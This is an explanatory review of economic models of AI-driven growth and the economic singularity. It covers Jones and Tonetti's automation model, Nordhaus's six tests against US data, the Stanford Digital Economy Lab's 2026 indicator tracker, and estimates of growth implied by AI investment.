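Jones and Tonetti tested the mechanism on US data. No statistical agency records when machines took over each task, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far each one was automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

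Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, so concentrating workers in 1.7% fewer tasks each year raises their effective productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4%. The actual rise was 2.3% a year, so none of it is left to be explained by people getting better at individual tasks. To account for the rest of productivity growth, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

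In these calculations, the gain from automating a task comes after the switch, as the task improves at the pace of machines instead of people. The switch itself adds nothing, because a firm makes it when machines and people cost the same. Jones and Tonetti therefore ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. The machines' products would have become so cheap that the capital share would have fallen to almost nothing instead of reaching 42%. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth (output growth beyond what additional capital and labor explain) between 1950 and 2023.

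The direction of this result is plausible, but the number is sensitive to the assumptions. It is 57% with σ at 0.1 and 134% with σ at 0.5, and the latter would mean that productivity fell. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no lost share for that case, but the minimum loss would be only a few percent with such a small advantage. The evidence for σ below 1 is better. Computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power soared, as we would expect if cheap computing can't replace other things.

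To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, output funds research, and research improves machines and automates more tasks. They run the model with two sets of parameter values.

| | Machines improve like those in all private business | Machines improve like those in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
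| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of the loop (above 1 explodes) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the first case, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The results also look the same for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or people must always do 3% of them. In the second case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. That simulation starts with growth at more than double the historical rate, so its dates are probably too early even if the model's other assumptions hold.

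These figures come from a March 2026 version, and Jones and Tonetti warned that its numbers might change. In a May talk, Jones presented a recalibrated fast case, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. He and Tonetti issued a new version of the paper in November. In his published essay, which also appeared in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Jones allows for growth above 5% a year once machines have taken over almost all the weak links. He has worked for the AI company Anthropic since June 30, an arrangement first discussed after the essay was in proofs.

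### Is slow automation built in?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Its single stock of ideas improves every task at once, but firms would aim research at the bottlenecks because the rewards are largest there. A single stock also can't represent AI that improves AI in particular. Coey also doubts that parameters fitted to past decades will stay the same when AI makes research more efficient, and proposes adding digital workers as a third input.

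The point about aiming research at bottlenecks is the strongest, because it addresses why weak links last. Digital workers would make less difference than it seems, since machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task. The important question is how soon machines can do the last tasks. AI that improves itself could also run into weak links of its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human researchers, computing power and data as possible bottlenecks.

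The blogger behind Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects faster automation, arguing that AI became general-purpose only about a decade ago, too recently to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still do some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

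The two sides disagree widely about how fast tasks will be automated. At 1.7% a year, cutting the share of tasks left to automate from 19% to 1% takes more than 170 years. Doing so between 2023 and 2030 would mean automating about a third of the remaining tasks every year, four times the 8% threshold in the worked example. Above that threshold, growth depends on saving but hardly on σ. In the example, growth of 30% would require people to save 35% of output instead of 21%, or each machine to produce about two-thirds more.

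Recent evidence favors faster automation, at least of cognitive work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, uses an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023. It is much less clear whether physical and organizational tasks will follow. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep exploding but still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4–5%, about twice the historical rate and well above the slow calibration.

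## Nordhaus's singularity model and its tests against US data

Nordhaus asked whether US data already show the start of an acceleration in growth, which is easier to check than how soon machines will do the last tasks. He dates the economic singularity to the year when growth driven by information technology passes 20%.

### Shifting what people buy

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Because people also need food, energy and each other's work, this decline speeds up overall growth only if consumers or producers switch to information technology so strongly that its share of spending rises even as its price falls.

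Suppose consumers buy information and handicrafts, and only information gets cheaper, by 10% a year. If σ measures how easily consumers replace one with the other, then

growth of (information spending / handicraft spending) = (σ − 1) × 10%

With σ at 1.25, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. Computers were about 2% of consumption in 2000, so their share would reach 2.6% after ten years, which is close to what happened. The shift would add only 0.06 percentage points to annual consumption growth. Even if all spending went to information, growth could not exceed 10%, the rate at which information improves, so this route can raise growth but can't produce a singularity. If σ is below 1, handicrafts come to dominate spending instead, which is Baumol's cost disease.

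Nordhaus tested this route on 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, checking whether categories with falling relative prices gained or lost share of spending. These categories generally lost share slightly, so shifts in demand slowed growth, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six categories of information goods and services, such as internet access and telephones, gained share as a group while getting cheaper, but he found no consistent sign of σ above 1 among them.

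### Replacing labor with information capital

The second route goes through production and can lead much further. Information capital means computers, software and related equipment and intellectual property. Nordhaus treats it as the only kind of capital and counts every other input as labor. In this model A improves only the capital, so the general production function becomes

Y = (0.5·(A·K)^r + 0.5·L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

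Under competition, the ratio of capital's income to labor's income is

capital income / labor income = (A·K / L)^r

When σ is above 1, r is positive, so the ratio rises without limit as capital improves and accumulates, and the capital share approaches 100%. When σ is below 1, the capital share goes to zero and output per worker eventually stops growing.

With a fixed number of workers, output growth is the capital share times the combined growth of A and K. A rising capital share therefore raises growth, but only by a limited amount. Saving makes growth accelerate without limit. Once labor contributes almost nothing, output is close to a constant times A·K, which produces a Type I explosion, as when machines do every task.

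Without depreciation, capital then grows at a rate proportional to A. If A improves by 10% a year, that growth rate also rises by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. A saving rate that initially adds 10 percentage points to capital growth adds 20 points after seven years and 40 after fourteen. Growth accelerates even though technology improves at a constant pace, because people keep investing in machines that are better at producing more machines.

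Nordhaus simulated this with σ at 1.25, A improving by 10% a year and a constant labor force. Growth takes off after about 70 years and passes 20% a year around when the capital share passes 80%.

The wait is long because σ is so close to 1. For the capital share to rise from a third to 80%, the ratio of capital income to labor income has to rise eightfold. With σ at 1.25, r is 0.2, so A·K per worker has to rise by a factor of 8^5, or about 33,000. The factor would be only 64 with σ at 2, but more than 8 billion with σ at 1.1. A small error in σ can therefore move the date by many decades.

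Nordhaus is not very concerned about physical limits. He points out that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion since the early computer ENIAC. But the energy needed to heat a house or move a ton of gravel has not fallen by anything close to that.

### Why wages rise while labor's share vanishes

In this production function, the marginal product of labor is

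wage = 0.5·(Y/L)^(1/σ)

so wage growth is the growth of output per worker divided by σ. With σ at 1.25 and output growing by 20% a year, wages grow by 16% and labor's share shrinks by about 4% a year. Wage growth in the simulation reaches 200% a year in year 80, by which time nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

In this formula, the disagreement with Hanson is over the value of σ. If σ were 5, wages would grow by only 4% a year when output grew by 20%, and with perfect substitutes they wouldn't grow at all. Workers prosper in Nordhaus's model because something about their work remains hard to replace, however much capital there is.

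He then divides workers into unskilled workers, for whom information capital is a perfect substitute, and skilled workers, for whom it is an imperfect one. The skilled wage takes off as before, while the unskilled wage falls with the price of capital. If income support means people won't work below a certain wage, employers eventually stop hiring unskilled workers. Nordhaus compares them to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who earned a premium for their rare gift for adding columns of figures until calculating machines arrived.

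The unskilled wage need not fall forever, though. If the economy starts with equal amounts of the two inputs and σ between them is 1.25, the wage levels off at about 6% of its starting value. The return on capital rises as growth accelerates, which eventually offsets the falling price of machines.

If computers instead replaced doctors, teachers and central bankers but not the people who plug in the equipment, skilled workers would move into unskilled jobs. Nordhaus expects wages would then be much more equal, because everyone would be doing work that machines can't fully replace.

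### Six tests

The 2015 draft had seven tests, five of them negative. They included whether wage growth was accelerating and whether capital was getting cheaper fast enough. In a January 2017 revision, Nordhaus dropped those two, added a test for mismeasured productivity, and changed the verdict on σ from negative to ambiguous. The published article has the same six tests as the revision, which gives these results:

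| Test | Prediction | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor | Above 1 | 1.08 for 1948–2014, or 0.66 allowing for a trend in technology | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital share | Rises toward 100% | Rising 0.47 points a year since 2000 | Positive, reaches 80% around 2100 |
| Capital-output ratio | Rises ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
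| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises toward 100% | Rising, mainly in intellectual property | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| Productivity outside information technology | Speeds up if statistics miss better computers | No general acceleration, 1987–2014 | Negative |

The first test is ambiguous because the data are consistent with σ either above or below 1. Since 1965, capital per worker and the capital share have risen together. If technology favored neither input, σ must have been above 1, and Nordhaus estimates 1.19 for those years. If technology steadily favored capital, σ could have been below 1, and all his estimates that allow for such a trend are below 1. His simulation also uses a σ of 1.25, which is near the top of the published range. Later estimates, such as Young's 0.4 to 0.5, make this test look closer to negative.

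For information capital, Nordhaus compared changes in each asset's share of the capital stock with changes in its price. The resulting σ for information-processing equipment is about 1.6 over 1929–2015 but 0.7 over 2000–15. In the later period, σ was 0.6 for computers alone and still 1.25 for software. Because the method attributes the whole change in share to price, it can't separate the effect of cheaper computers from that of new uses for them. But the fall in σ since 2000 is consistent with the decline that Jones and Tonetti found in computers' share of business income.

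The sixth test addresses a complaint from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If statisticians underestimate how much an airline's computers have improved, the airline appears to produce more with the same inputs, so its measured productivity grows faster. Nordhaus found only one standout industry, computers and electronics, whose productivity grew 8% a year.

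That test can't detect gains that go straight to consumers, whose purchases of information technology come to about 2.5% of GDP. If the data missed 10 percentage points of annual productivity growth there, they would understate overall productivity growth by 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%), ten times the 0.025 points Nordhaus calculates. Nordhaus shouldn't dismiss an error that would equal a quarter of measured productivity growth in 2000–14, although it would be far too small to hide a singularity.

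Nordhaus concluded in the revision that the singularity is not near, and in the published article he called this conclusion tentative. Much of the evidence was old by 2021. The data files on consumption and the capital stock that he deposited with the article date from June 2014.

### A steady pace is the weak assumption

Capital's share of income can't exceed 100%, so extending it in a straight line to 2100 looks crude. A better scale is the share's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of capital income to labor income. In Nordhaus's model, this rises in a straight line whenever A·K per worker grows at a constant rate.

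Projecting the odds (the capital share divided by the labor share) instead of the capital share itself makes little difference. With a capital share of roughly 40% in 2015, a rise of 0.47 percentage points a year increases the odds by about 2% a year. For the share to reach 80%, the odds must rise from 0.67 to 4, which would take about 90 years at that rate.

The assumption that the pace stays constant matters far more. In the model being tested, faster growth builds capital faster, so the pace should increase. If the yearly gain in log-odds grew by 10% a year, the capital share would reach 80% after about 23 years. So although the projection fairly describes where the old trend led, it is a poor estimate of when a singularity would arrive.

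### Could past data reveal a threshold?

Nordhaus describes the singularity as the crossing of "some boundary", but his model has none. σ is the same in year 1 as in year 70, so if the economy were on this path, the capital share and productivity growth should have shown signs of it for decades. The tests are good at ruling out this kind of singularity, in which σ stays constant.

The tests provide much weaker evidence against a singularity that begins when machines become able to do something new. In one of Nordhaus's own examples, labor productivity doubles when an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, but becomes infinite when it goes from one to none. Data from the first change would not predict the second. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, labor can keep most of the income until machines take over the last tasks and growth explodes. The capital share would not predict the explosion,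 and σ would be below 1 all along.

The capital-output test has a different problem, since its direction depends on how capital is measured. Nordhaus adjusts capital for quality, so a computer twice as powerful counts double. By that measure, the ratio rises in his model, but only up to a ceiling. If capital is measured by what it cost to build, the ratio has to fall, because capital can't grow quickly unless each unit produces a lot. In the earlier example, with 21% of output saved, the ratio would fall from 3 at 2% growth to 0.84 at 20% growth. A slowly falling ratio is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

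In *Failed Singularity Model*, his response to the 2015 draft, Hanson accepted the negative result. He noted that the data rejected four of the six predictions he counted and that, separately, the best estimates put σ below 1. But he wrote that this was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better. Jones and Tonetti's model is probably the best candidate so far. It fits US data since 1950 with σ at 0.3 and still allows growth to explode.

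### The scoreboard in 2026

Nordhaus hoped his tests would become a regularly updated scoreboard. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), whose researchers include Trammell, comes close to that, with 12 indicators updated monthly. It keeps three of his six tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It drops σ because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain, and the capital-output ratio because it could move either way. It also drops hidden productivity because nobody measures it regularly, though the lab plans to add its own measure.

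For each indicator, they fit a trend to data up to 2019, usually from 1997, and simulate how far ordinary fluctuations could carry it from its 2010 level. A recent one-year average in the top 5% of simulated values counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild. The bottom 20% counts as contradictory, and everything else is neutral. These were the ratings on July 1, 2026:

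| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of private nonresidential assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of labor productivity and of total factor productivity; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

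The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the 12 reached "mild" or "strong", while two or three would be expected to do so by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But three of those six measure overlapping kinds of information capital. Because the comparison is with 2010, an older trend can also earn a strong rating just by continuing, as both of the strong ones did. Growth and productivity, where a singularity would eventually have to appear, showed no break.

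The supply-chain measures track how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital after counting every supplier's wages. If that share reached 100% for electronics, machines would be making machines with no paid labor at any stage, which is the loop behind the explosive growth in Nordhaus's model. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly.

Interest rates are the most recent indicator to show movement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated them neutral in an earlier version of its tracker, then called the Takeoff Tracker. The lab expects faster growth to raise interest rates because people who expect to be much richer save less unless they earn more interest, and because more productive capital pays a higher return. Nordhaus wrote in 2017 that accelerating growth would drive interest rates to zero, but his equations support the lab's view, since output per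 unit of capital rises with A.

### Reading expectations from investment

Investment may reveal an acceleration sooner, because firms have to build data centers before anyone can use them. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Company and analyst forecasts put it at $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, or 3.4% of US GDP.

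They then ask how productive AI would have to be for this spending to break even. In their model a firm adds capital until

capital share × (productivity / capital)^(1 − capital share) = required return + wear

If the right side is constant, the ratio of productivity to capital is too, so a firm that expects its productivity to double wants twice as much capital. To match the surge in investment, AI-sector productivity must rise by a factor of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter add a two-year period with a 50% chance each year of another jump of the same size. Cumulative GDP growth by 2030 is then 5 to 58 percentage points higher than without the booms, and AI makes up 8% to 39% of the economy.

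A short calculation roughly reproduces that range. If AI starts at about 3% of the economy, multiplying its output by 2.7 adds 5% to GDP. Three such jumps multiply AI output by about 20 and add 56% to GDP. Spread over four years, that is growth of about 12% a year, which is below Nordhaus's threshold, though Wachter and Wachter call it the "singularity" scenario.

The calculation works only if the price of AI output doesn't fall as its quantity grows, which Wachter and Wachter's formula for firms' earnings assumes. In computing, however, prices collapsed as quantities soared. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that AI and the rest of the economy may be complements, but represent this only as a chance that no further jumps occur. Firms may also be investing to take customers from each other, which can be profitable for the winner without adding much to total output. And firms may be wrong about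 the returns, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s, when their investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

Their results also complicate the Stanford reading of interest rates. They expect long-run growth of about 7% a year, yet safe interest rates rise by only about half a point, because people facing such an uncertain future want safe assets. The extra return investors demand on shares over the safe rate rises by about 3 points instead. If that is right, safe rates could stay close to normal even while investors expected extraordinary growth.
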